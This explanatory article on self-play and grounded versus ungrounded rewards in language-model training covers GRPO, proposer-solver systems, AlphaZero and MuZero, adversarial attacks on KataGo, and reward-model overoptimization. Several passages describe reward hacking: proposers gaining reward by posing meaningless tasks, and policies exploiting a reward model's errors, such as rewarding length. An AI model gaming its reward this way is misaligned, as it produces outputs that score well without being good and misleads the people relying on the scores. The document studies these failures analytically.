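# Grounded and ungrounded self-play in language model training

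## Self-play and what decides success in it

Self-play is a way of training a machine-learning model in which the model supplies its own opponents or tasks. It became known through games, where programs that played against themselves matched or surpassed human players at backgammon, Go, chess and poker. One of these programs, DeepMind's AlphaZero, started with little more than the rules. Since 2025, a series of papers has applied self-play to large language models. One copy of a model writes a maths question or a small programming puzzle, another copy tries to solve it, and both learn from the result. The method is appealing because nobody has to write the questions or mark the answers by hand.

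Self-play needs a way to decide whether an attempt succeeded. In chess, the rules determine this, and training can't change what counts as checkmate. When a language model makes up its own question, there may be no such independent standard. Sometimes a computer can check the answer by running a program or verifying a formal proof. Otherwise, many systems use the model itself, by taking a vote among its answers or prompting it for a grade, and then train the model on those results.

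### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, using a reward to score the outcome. The policy is a rule that takes in the history so far and gives a probability to each possible next action. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models, where the history is the text and observations so far and the actions are mainly the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model writes next. The reward is a number, often 1 for success and 0 for failure.

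A policy-gradient update turns rewards into learning. The model samples an answer and receives a reward, and the training program compares that reward with a baseline, roughly what the model could expect to score. The difference is the advantage. If it is positive, the program nudges the network's weights so that the same answer becomes more probable next time; if it is negative, less probable. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, write the direction of the nudge as

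∇J = average of [ A(q, a) × ∇ log π(a | q) ],

where q is the task, a the answer, A the advantage and π(a | q) the probability that the policy gives that answer.

The baseline has to come from somewhere. An older method, PPO, commonly trains a second network to predict it, and for language models that network is often about as large as the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which most of the self-play systems below use in some form, does without it. The model answers the same task several times, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

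Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.

Suppose eight answers to one question include two correct ones. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026) calls this the zero-reward barrier. The model also learns nothing when all eight answers are correct. A model trained this way therefore needs a steady supply of tasks that it gets right some of the time, which is a large part of why researchers want the model to write its own.

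These formulas work the same way whatever produced the rewards. Yang and colleagues point out that the reward source determines what the model learns to do, while the optimizer determines only how it gets there. If the answer key is faulty, GRPO will make the faulty answers more likely.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from automatically checking the final result, for instance by comparing it with a known solution or running a test suite. The model can use any reasoning to reach that result. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines RLVR by its dataset of tasks paired with correct answers, and notes that people still have to assemble this dataset. The paper's own system tries to remove that need by having the model write small programs and running them in Python to get the answers.

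The word "verifiable" can mean only that a program can carry out the check. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) reward a model for matching the most common answer among its own samples, and they too call this reward verifiable. A program can verify the match, but the match doesn't establish that the answer is true.

### Symmetric and asymmetric self-play

In symmetric self-play, two copies of a model play opposite sides of the same game. Chess and Go are zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss, and training aims at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. Self-play is convenient here because the opponent improves as fast as the learner, which keeps the difficulty matched to the learner's skill. Legal moves also always lead to legal positions, and the rules determine the result when the game ends.

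In asymmetric self-play, a proposer sets tasks and a solver attempts them. *The Chase Is the Curriculum* points to earlier work by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, outside language models, that already aimed to generate tasks at the edge of the learner's ability. The language-model papers also call the proposer the Challenger or Conjecturer, and sometimes call the solver the Reasoner. The two roles may share one set of weights, as in Absolute Zero, or start as copies of the same model and train separately, as in R-Zero.

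The solver is rewarded for succeeding, while the proposer usually earns more when the solver struggles. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) starts with a difficulty reward of 1 minus the solver's average score, then subtracts a penalty for repetitive tasks and punishes malformed ones. Without further checks, a question with no answer would be scored as very difficult, so the proposer could be rewarded for posing meaningless tasks, an exploit with no equivalent in chess.

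### Four decisions in every loop

A proposer might write the question "How many positive whole numbers below 1,000 are divisible by 7 but not by 5?" The training system has to settle four things before a solver can learn from the question.

1. Is the task valid? It should make sense and have an answer.
2. What is the correct answer? Here it is 114.
3. Does a given attempt match that answer?
4. Is the task worth training on, given what the solver can already do?

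A decision is grounded when it depends on something that the model in training cannot change by changing its beliefs, such as the rules of a game or the result of running a program or a proof checker. It is ungrounded when it depends only on the outputs of that model or a copy of it.

For the question above, a few lines of code can count the numbers and return 114. A system without code might instead sample ten answers from the solver and use the most common one as the reference answer. If the solver tends to omit the second condition, that answer will be 142, the count of all multiples of 7. An ordinary text comparison will then mark every "142" as correct. Training reinforces the error even though the comparison is grounded, because the reference answer is not. "Grounded" therefore describes one part of a system, and calling the whole system grounded can hide an ungrounded part that determines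 what the solver learns.

The fourth decision is less obvious, since whether a task suits the solver necessarily depends on the solver. How grounded the decision is depends on the grader used to measure it. Absolute Zero uses the pass rate, the share of attempts that the grader accepts, and its grader is Python. R-Zero uses a similar-looking number, the share of answers that agree with the vote. If all ten samples give the same wrong answer, agreement is 100%, and R-Zero discards the question as too easy.

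In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the proposer writes questions from documents that the solver never sees. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a Judge to the proposer and solver, and one model plays all three roles.

| System | Is the task valid? | What is the correct answer? | Does the attempt match? | Is it worth training on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Game rules | Winning condition in the rules | Rules score the final position | No separate choice; the opponent keeps pace |
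| Absolute Zero | Python run | Python's output | Python comparison | Pass rate under Python |
| SPICE | Format check | The model, reading a document | Rule-based comparison | Spread in the solver's correctness |
| R-Zero | Format check and agreement band | Majority vote of the solver | Comparison with the vote | Closeness to 50% agreement |
| Multi-Agent Evolve | The model's quality score | No reference answer | The model's own score | One minus the model's average score |

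Only AlphaZero's row is fully grounded. Absolute Zero comes close, because Python checks that a proposed program runs, avoids forbidden packages and gives the same output twice. But in one of its three task types, the model also writes the solver a message describing the program, and the system does not constrain that message.

SPICE is hard to classify as grounded or ungrounded. The document comes from outside the model, and the solver can't change it. But the model itself chooses the question and takes the answer from the document, and the validity test checks only whether the output parses. Liu and colleagues call R-Zero "ungrounded" and their own method grounded. These labels fairly describe where the facts come from, but they don't indicate how often the model misreads them.

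In Multi-Agent Evolve, the model judges everything except formatting. A question enters the pool if the Judge gives it at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Judge trains along with the other roles, and its only reward is for producing a score that a program can read, whether or not that score is accurate.

Some graders fit neither label neatly. A reward model, a network trained to score answers, may come from a different developer and stay frozen throughout training. The solver cannot change the reward model but can still learn to write the kinds of answers it overrates. The term "learned grader" covers this case along with votes and self-judgement, since all of them can give a high score to a poor answer.

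### Silver and Sutton's case for grounded rewards

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating human data will not take AI much beyond human ability. They write that the human data that can still improve a strong model is running out and, by definition, contains no new theorems or technologies. A model must therefore produce its own experience, which must get richer as the model gets stronger.

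Language models have mostly learned from what Silver and Sutton call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates a proposed answer before anyone has acted on it. The expert cannot reward an idea whose merit they fail to see, so their understanding limits what the model can learn. A grounded reward comes from the consequences of acting on the answer. People can still provide it. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty gives a grounded signal, whereas an expert who approves the recipe in advance does not.

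They support this with a historical example. A model trained to match the best human answers of 1,000 years ago might have explained physical events in theistic terms, and one trained on answers from 300 years ago might have used Newtonian terms. People got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world. Without such tests, they argue, a model becomes an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge. Their modern example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proof system.

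The ceiling argument seems right to me wherever a rater's judgment stands in for actual results, and it applies at least as strongly to a model that grades itself. Chu and colleagues make the same point about a frozen Judge. Once the solver has exhausted the distinctions the Judge can draw, more training yields no signal. The positive half of the case is weaker. AlphaProof and AlphaZero both worked where an exact check was available, and Silver and Sutton concede that agents like AlphaZero never progressed to open-ended problems with ill-defined rewards. For those problems they sketch a learned grader with grounded inputs, a neural network that selects and combines real-world signals to suit a user's goal and adapts to the user's feedback. If the goal is "improve my fitness", the signals might be heart rate, sleep and step counts.

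A signal can also be real and still be the wrong target. Silver and Sutton's list of possible rewards includes profit, likes and exam results, but teachers can raise exam results without their pupils learning more. Raising a reward without doing what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. Silver and Sutton expect user feedback to catch much of it, and grant that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

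### Schaul's conditions for a closed loop

Schaul (2024), in the Google DeepMind position paper *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, begins with an agent in a system closed off from the world, where the agent's outputs influence what it learns from next. An observer outside the system can measure the performance they care about, but their assessment never reaches the system. The agent therefore learns from a proxy, such as a reward function or a critic, that the designers built in at the start.

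Schaul names three conditions for such a system to keep improving. Its feedback must be informative and stay aligned with what the observer wants. Its coverage must be broad enough, meaning that the data it generates for itself must not narrow to a small part of what the observer cares about. It also needs scale, meaning enough computing power and memory, which Schaul expects to become available with time. In the abstract, Schaul describes the three conditions as sufficient for mastering any capability, but in the body of the paper, as necessary. The paper's arguments are informal and prove neither claim.

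Feedback is the hardest condition to meet. Reinforcement learning uses feedback to correct behaviour, but it has no comparable way to correct the feedback itself. Schaul finds a problem with each of the usual sources. Next-word prediction is grounded but poorly matched to what users want. Human preferences match what users want by definition, but they come from outside a system that is meant to be closed. A reward model trained on those preferences fits inside the system but can be exploited there.

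Good feedback does not guarantee coverage either. A grader that ranks every answer correctly does not help if the agent never produces the better answer. In a proposer-solver loop, feedback depends mostly on the correct answer and how the solver's answer is matched against it, while coverage depends on which tasks the system accepts and rewards. So a loop with a perfect grader can still fail if its proposer keeps writing the same puzzle.

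Schaul's worked example is a closed system for mathematics with a proof checker such as Lean, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and a reward of 1 for each new verified proof of a statement in the collection. The agent may also invent lemmas and store them for reuse. The observer waits for the system to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Schaul admits that the example avoids most of the difficulty, because mathematics has a checker that most conversation lacks.

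For everything else, Schaul proposes many narrow "language games", each with its own rules and scoring function, reasoning that a reliable score is easier to design for a small game than for language as a whole. Something must then choose which games to play, and Schaul suggests judging each game afterwards by whether playing it helped. If the agent also invents the games, the outer task of inventing and choosing them has no well-defined feedback, and the paper leaves open whether a measure such as learning progress could provide it.

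Schaul is much more hopeful about closed systems than Silver and Sutton are about ungrounded ones, but the two positions conflict less than they appear to, because a closed system can be grounded. Schaul's closed system includes a proof checker, which is also what Silver and Sutton praise in AlphaProof. Where no checker exists, they disagree about whether a language-based critic can stay aligned while a model trains against it.

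*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the signals they use, from formal verifiers at the top to a model's unaided assessment of itself at the bottom. Papers that use higher-ranked signals demonstrate stronger improvement. This is a pattern across the literature, not a controlled comparison, because the papers also differ in models and tasks.

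J-Zero tries to repair the feedback from inside the self-play loop. Chu and colleagues retrain the Judge on pairs of answers, inferring which answer is better from how the model produced them. For example, they prefer the solver's answer to the proposer's because only the solver has trained to answer. They report gains through at least ten rounds, whereas the competing methods declined after two. However, the Judge began as a reward model that others had already trained, so the loop was never closed in Schaul's sense. The inferred rankings are also reasonable assumptions that nothing outside the loop confirms.

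## How AlphaZero learns from results the rules certify

AlphaZero is a successor to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the professional Go player Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo's designers first trained a network to imitate about 30 million moves by strong human players, as Dean recounts in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026). They then improved the network by having it play earlier versions of itself.

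AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started the program from random play and gave it little more than the rules of Go (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, *Nature*, October 2017). Two months later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

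### One training cycle

AlphaZero has a single neural network. It takes a board position s and produces two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s).

Here p gives a probability for each possible move, v is a number from −1 to 1 that estimates the final result for the player whose turn it is, and θ stands for the network's weights. The weights start out random, so at first both outputs are useless.

The program doesn't play straight from p. In each position it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by building a tree of possible continuations. One simulation starts at the current position, follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain, and adds it. The network evaluates the new position once, and the search passes that value back to every move on the path. AlphaZero runs 800 simulations per move during training. Promising moves attract more of them,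 and the program turns the visit counts into probabilities:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/τ),

where N(a) is the number of simulations that went through move a, the sum runs over all legal moves b, and τ is a "temperature". AlphaGo Zero used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves of a game, playing each move in proportion to its visits, and then lowered τ almost to zero, which means always playing the most-visited move. It also mixed random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that moves the network had written off still got an occasional try.

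The same network plays both sides until the game ends. The rules then return the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, from the viewpoint of the player to move in each position. The program stores s, π and z for every position of the game, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖².

The term (z − v)² is the squared gap between the actual result z and the predicted result v. The sum is a cross-entropy, which is smallest when the network's move probabilities match the search's. The last term, a small constant λ times the sum of the squared weights, discourages overfitting. The adjusted network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats.

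### One search step with numbers

At each position in the tree, a simulation takes the move with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where U(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through move a, from the perspective of the player choosing the move. P(s, a) is the network's probability for the move, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has visited it, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. U is a bonus that is larger for moves the network gives a high probability and shrinks as a move is visited more.

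Take an invented position with three legal moves, after 16 simulations and with c = 1:

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.30 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The network gives A a higher probability, but B has led to better positions, so the 17th simulation goes through B. Suppose it finds a strong reply by the opponent, and the network values the new position at −0.90. The average for B drops from 0.30 to (5 × 0.30 − 0.90) / 6 = 0.10. B's total is now about 0.28 against 0.32 for A, so the 18th simulation goes through A.

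If the search stopped at 17 simulations, the visits would be 10, 6 and 1. With τ = 1, that gives training targets of 0.59, 0.35 and 0.06, compared with the network's 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Training would therefore slightly raise B's probability and lower C's. With 800 simulations, the search can move much further from the network's initial probabilities.

Silver and colleagues measured how much search adds by rating AlphaGo Zero with and without it on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. The network scored 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 with search. Because the search finds better moves than the network does alone, the network improves by learning to imitate it, and the next search starts from a better network.

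### The learned evaluator inside AlphaZero

Most simulations stop long before the game is over, at positions the rules don't score, so the search relies on v to evaluate them. AlphaZero thus contains a learned evaluator, which affects both the moves it plays and the targets π it trains on. Only z and the results of the few simulations that reach the end of a game come from the rules.

Self-play works here because the game result, z, keeps correcting the network's value estimate, v. If the network overrates positions in which its king is exposed, the search will favour them, and the program will play them and lose. The rules assign −1 to each of those positions, and training lowers v. Errors that attract the search therefore lead to games that correct them. A search over text with a learned judge may never receive a comparable correction.

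AlphaZero also benefits from averaging over many evaluations. Traditional chess engines assume best play by both sides and carry a single leaf evaluation back to the current position, which lets the largest error through. Silver and colleagues expect averaging to cancel out the errors across a large subtree. That reasoning applies to scattered errors, but if the network misjudges a whole class of positions in the same direction, the average will be wrong too.

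AlphaGo Zero let the learned evaluator decide results in one case, resignation. To save computing time, the program resigned when its estimated chance of winning fell below a threshold, so v could end a game before the rules had scored it. If the network wrongly rated some type of position as hopeless, the program might have kept resigning such positions without ever playing on and correcting the error. The designers therefore switched resignation off in 10% of games, played those to the end, and set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations came in games the program could have won.

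An exact result can also differ from the one people would recognise. Human players settle a Go score partly by agreeing which stones are dead, and their scoring rules are not well defined if play stops too early. AlphaGo Zero trained under Tromp-Taylor scoring, a version a computer can apply to any final position. AlphaZero's designers counted chess games that ran too long as draws. People made these choices about what to reward before training began.

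### MuZero and the part that stays exact

AlphaZero uses the exact rules both during its search and at the end of the game, so it leaves open where exactness matters more. MuZero helps separate the two uses by replacing the rules in the search with a model that a network learns (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*).

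MuZero has three learned functions. A representation function h turns the observed board into a hidden state, a list of numbers with no prescribed meaning. A dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible move, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. A prediction function f returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does:

s⁰ = h(observations), (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ), (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ),

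where k counts the moves into the imagined future. The substitute takes over three jobs that the rules do in AlphaZero's search: working out the position after a move, listing the legal moves, and recognising the end of the game. MuZero checks legality only for the move it is about to play. Deeper in the tree it may consider illegal moves, or carry on after the game would have ended.

The training targets still come from real play. After each real move, the actual game supplies the next board, and when a board game ends, the rules determine the result. Training unrolls the model for five steps and compares its predicted rewards with the observed ones, its values with the final result, and its move probabilities with those of the search. The hidden states don't have to resemble a board, as long as they lead to accurate predictions.

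MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. In Go, its learned model also still worked well in searches of ten seconds, about a hundred times longer than the searches it trained with. In Atari games, extra search stopped helping at around 100 simulations, which Schrittwieser and colleagues attributed to a less accurate model.

An approximate model of the game is therefore good enough for planning, as long as real outcomes keep correcting it. The MuZero experiments did not test the reverse, where planning uses the exact rules but a learned guess replaces the final score. The argument against it is that real results eventually correct wrong predictions inside the search, but nothing later in the loop would correct a wrong result.

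### What the improvement relies on

In its first full run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself over three days. It then won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, after 40 days and 29 million games, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-play network did, but played worse.

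AlphaZero got its results faster, using 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to play games and 64 to train. It overtook the chess engine Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi engine Elmo in under two. In matches of 100 games, it beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

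The explanation for this steady improvement depends on several properties of the games and the method:

- The results are exact. Training has no scoring errors to amplify.
- The rules are fixed. A result from the first hour means the same as one from the last.
- The opponent improves in step, and the game is zero-sum. A trick that works only against weak play stops paying once the opponent, which is the same network, learns the answer. The two sides cannot both profit by making the game easy.
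- The task stays the same. Every game starts from the standard opening position, and winning from there is what the designers want. No proposer can drift towards trivial or meaningless tasks.
- Search beats the raw policy. If it didn't, imitating the search would teach the network nothing.

Search during training is the easiest of these to replace. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained a Go program called QZero without search. Its network estimates the value of each move directly, and training adjusts each estimate to agree with the estimates for the opponent's replies. The sign is reversed because Go is zero-sum. After five months of training on seven graphics cards, QZero reached a level comparable to AlphaGo's, though not AlphaZero's.

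QZero's network starts with random weights, so its estimates of the replies are also random, and training on them may never improve the network. Liu and Wang solved this with an "ignition" stage that uses the final results of games as the targets. The network learns mainly from its own estimates only after this stage, and even then the rules score the last position of each game.

The approach also works in games where players cannot see everything. In Stratego, each player arranges an army that the opponent cannot see. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) report in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* that earlier projects with budgets in the millions had failed to reach the level of the best humans. Their program combined self-play with search during play and far exceeded that level for a few thousand dollars. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io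 Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for an online strategy game with ordinary policy-gradient updates and a reward only for winning or losing. Training took seven days on four graphics cards, and the program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

These programs differ in how they search, how they learn and what the players can see, but in all of them the rules of a fixed game determine who won.

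### Convergence and cycling

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows a Nash equilibrium strategy gives opponents no weakness to exploit. DeepMind (2022), describing its Stratego program DeepNash, wrote that perfectly unexploitable play wins at least 50% of the time. A program that only beats its own previous version has achieved much less.

In rock-paper-scissors, a program can beat its previous version in every game without getting better overall. Suppose each new version learns the best reply to the one before it. If the current version always plays rock, the next always plays paper, the one after that scissors, and the third update brings back rock. AlphaGo Zero's promotion test would not have detected this cycle. A new network replaced the current best if it won more than 55% of 400 games between them, so each new version would have passed.

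The equilibrium strategy in rock, paper, scissors is to choose at random, with each option equally likely. Players can approach it through fictitious play, where each responds to the average of the opponent's whole history instead of the latest version. As play cycles through rock, paper and scissors, the average approaches one third each. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, note that idealised forms of self-play like this provably converge to a Nash equilibrium.

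AlphaZero does not meet the conditions of that proof. It keeps one network, trains it on recent games, and finds good but imperfect replies. A separate theorem shows that the tree search's value converges to the minimax value, the result under perfect play by both sides, as the number of simulations grows without limit. But Dean puts the number of positions in Go's game tree at roughly 10^360, and AlphaZero runs 800 simulations. Neither theorem guarantees that the trained program is free of weaknesses.

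There were still decent reasons to expect self-play to avoid cycles in Go. Unlike in rock-paper-scissors, the players take turns and can see the whole state of the game, so perfect play needs no randomness and cycles can occur only among imperfect players. Silver and colleagues saw AlphaGo Zero improve smoothly, without the oscillations that earlier research had led people to expect. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that games such as Go become more transitive as skill rises, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A will usually beat C. On that view, a program far above human level should have been free of cycles.

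### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does, and plays far better than any human. Wang and colleagues trained adversary programs solely to beat it. These adversaries played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from their own moves. During search, they could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but they had no access to its weights.

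The first adversary, trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo, won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under Tromp-Taylor scoring. KataGo had trained under that scoring, so passing early was a mistake by the standard of its own reward. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this attack completely.

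The team then attacked the patched program and found a deeper weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. More search reduced the adversary's win rate, but it still won 72% of 50 games against KataGo with 10 million simulations per move, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

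This adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but even amateurs beat the adversary. Researchers had expected this rock-paper-scissors pattern to fade at such a high level of skill. The adversary's strategy doesn't require superhuman calculation, since a Go expert on the team learned it from the game records. The expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, in one case after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

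KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and tried two others. In one, an attacker and a defender trained against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the team replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. New attacks beat all of them:

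| Defence | New attack | KataGo-style program's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in self-play, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in self-play, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, which wins through a needless sacrifice | 512 | 91% |
| Positions from both newer attacks added, May 2024 | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
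| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attack won 81% of its games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. However, Tseng and colleagues found that humans can carry out several of the successful attacks, and that the variations that defeated a trained defender barely change the problem for a human player.

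Every game that KataGo learned from had a correct result, so the scoring was not at fault. Part of the trouble is coverage, which Schaul treats as a separate condition from good feedback. The value network gets corrections only for positions that come up, and a program playing its own copy is unlikely to build a ring that neither side can attack well. A certified win in self-play shows only that the program played well enough to beat its copy.

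The defended programs saw many ring positions and still failed on slightly different ones, so coverage can't be the full explanation. They had learned to handle the examples without learning the general idea. Because the transformer shared the weakness, Tseng and colleagues name self-play, by elimination, as a likely cause, though they allow that deep learning in general could be responsible. They suggest that playing a single opponent with the same strength and the same way of evaluating positions may discourage exploration.

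One proposal is to train against a wider range of opponents, either by collecting many more attacks or by using methods that maintain a population of different strategies. Finding the attacks takes most of the computing power. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders.

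## Search and selection when the evaluator is learned

AlphaZero improves by training its network to copy the better moves that its search finds. A language model can similarly write many answers to a question, or many versions of each step, and train on the ones that score best. But for most text, the only score available comes from another trained model.

A learned evaluator can guide the search by estimating which unfinished answers are worth continuing, as AlphaZero's value network does for game positions. It can also judge finished answers, whereas AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to score finished games. Poor guidance wastes computing time and causes the search to miss good answers, but an exact final check still keeps wrong answers out of the training data. When a learned evaluator replaces that check, some wrong answers enter the data.

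### Best-of-n selection

The simplest kind of search is best-of-n. The model answers the same question n times, an evaluator scores each answer, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. The model itself improves only when it trains on the selected answers.

DeepSeek used a closely related method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), sampling several answers to each reasoning question and keeping only the correct ones, which yielded about 600,000 training examples. When the check is exact, sampling more answers can only help. A solver that is right 2% of the time has about a 73% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 64 independent attempts, which the check will then find.

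A reward model gives a less reliable score. It is usually a language model with an extra output for a single number, trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. To compare how hard different methods push against such a model, researchers use the KL divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

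with a natural logarithm. That gives 1.2 for n = 8, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

### Why more search finds more of the evaluator's mistakes

Suppose an evaluator's score is an answer's true quality plus a random error. The highest-scoring of many answers will probably be good, but its error will probably be in its favour too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out how the gain divides when quality and error are independent and normally distributed:

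expected true gain = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If the evaluator's random error has the same variance as the answers' true quality, an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better than average. Random error of this kind makes high scores too optimistic, but a higher score still means a better answer on average.

True quality can fall if the reward model's errors are larger among the answers that selection favours. A reward model trained on ordinary answers, where longer ones were usually better, may reward length, and an intensive search will then find answers far longer than any in the training data. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues expect failures on unfamiliar answers to explain most of the decline they observed.

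Measuring that decline with human raters would have cost too much, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from the labels. The team then optimised answers against a proxy and used the gold model to see what had happened to their quality. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

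R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

α sets the early gain and β sets the later loss, and both depend on the reward model and its training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n gain is 0.86 at n = 8, peaks at 1.25 around n = 1,400, and falls to 1.16 at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results of a run up to n = 60,000.

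Larger proxies and more data reduced the damage, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point worked much like stopping early.

Retraining the reward model during training should also help. If training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that each round brings new labels from the real target. A self-play loop that relabels answers with its own model doesn't meet the second condition.

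### Measurements with newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to know how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they prove that

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

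where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given question.

The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the labels cannot identify the best response from a larger pool. The best of m normal draws lies only about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean, so with p = 1, raising M from 600 to 300,000 lifts the ceiling by only about 37%. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), the labels provide no further information about quality, and more optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

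Aouad and colleagues generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 test questions and recorded the best gold score that each proxy could reach. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line in M explained only 57.1%. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the steeply diminishing returns are more certain than the curve's exact shape. The team has not yet tested the law with human preferences or by training a policy.

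Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a model directly on preference pairs, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality.

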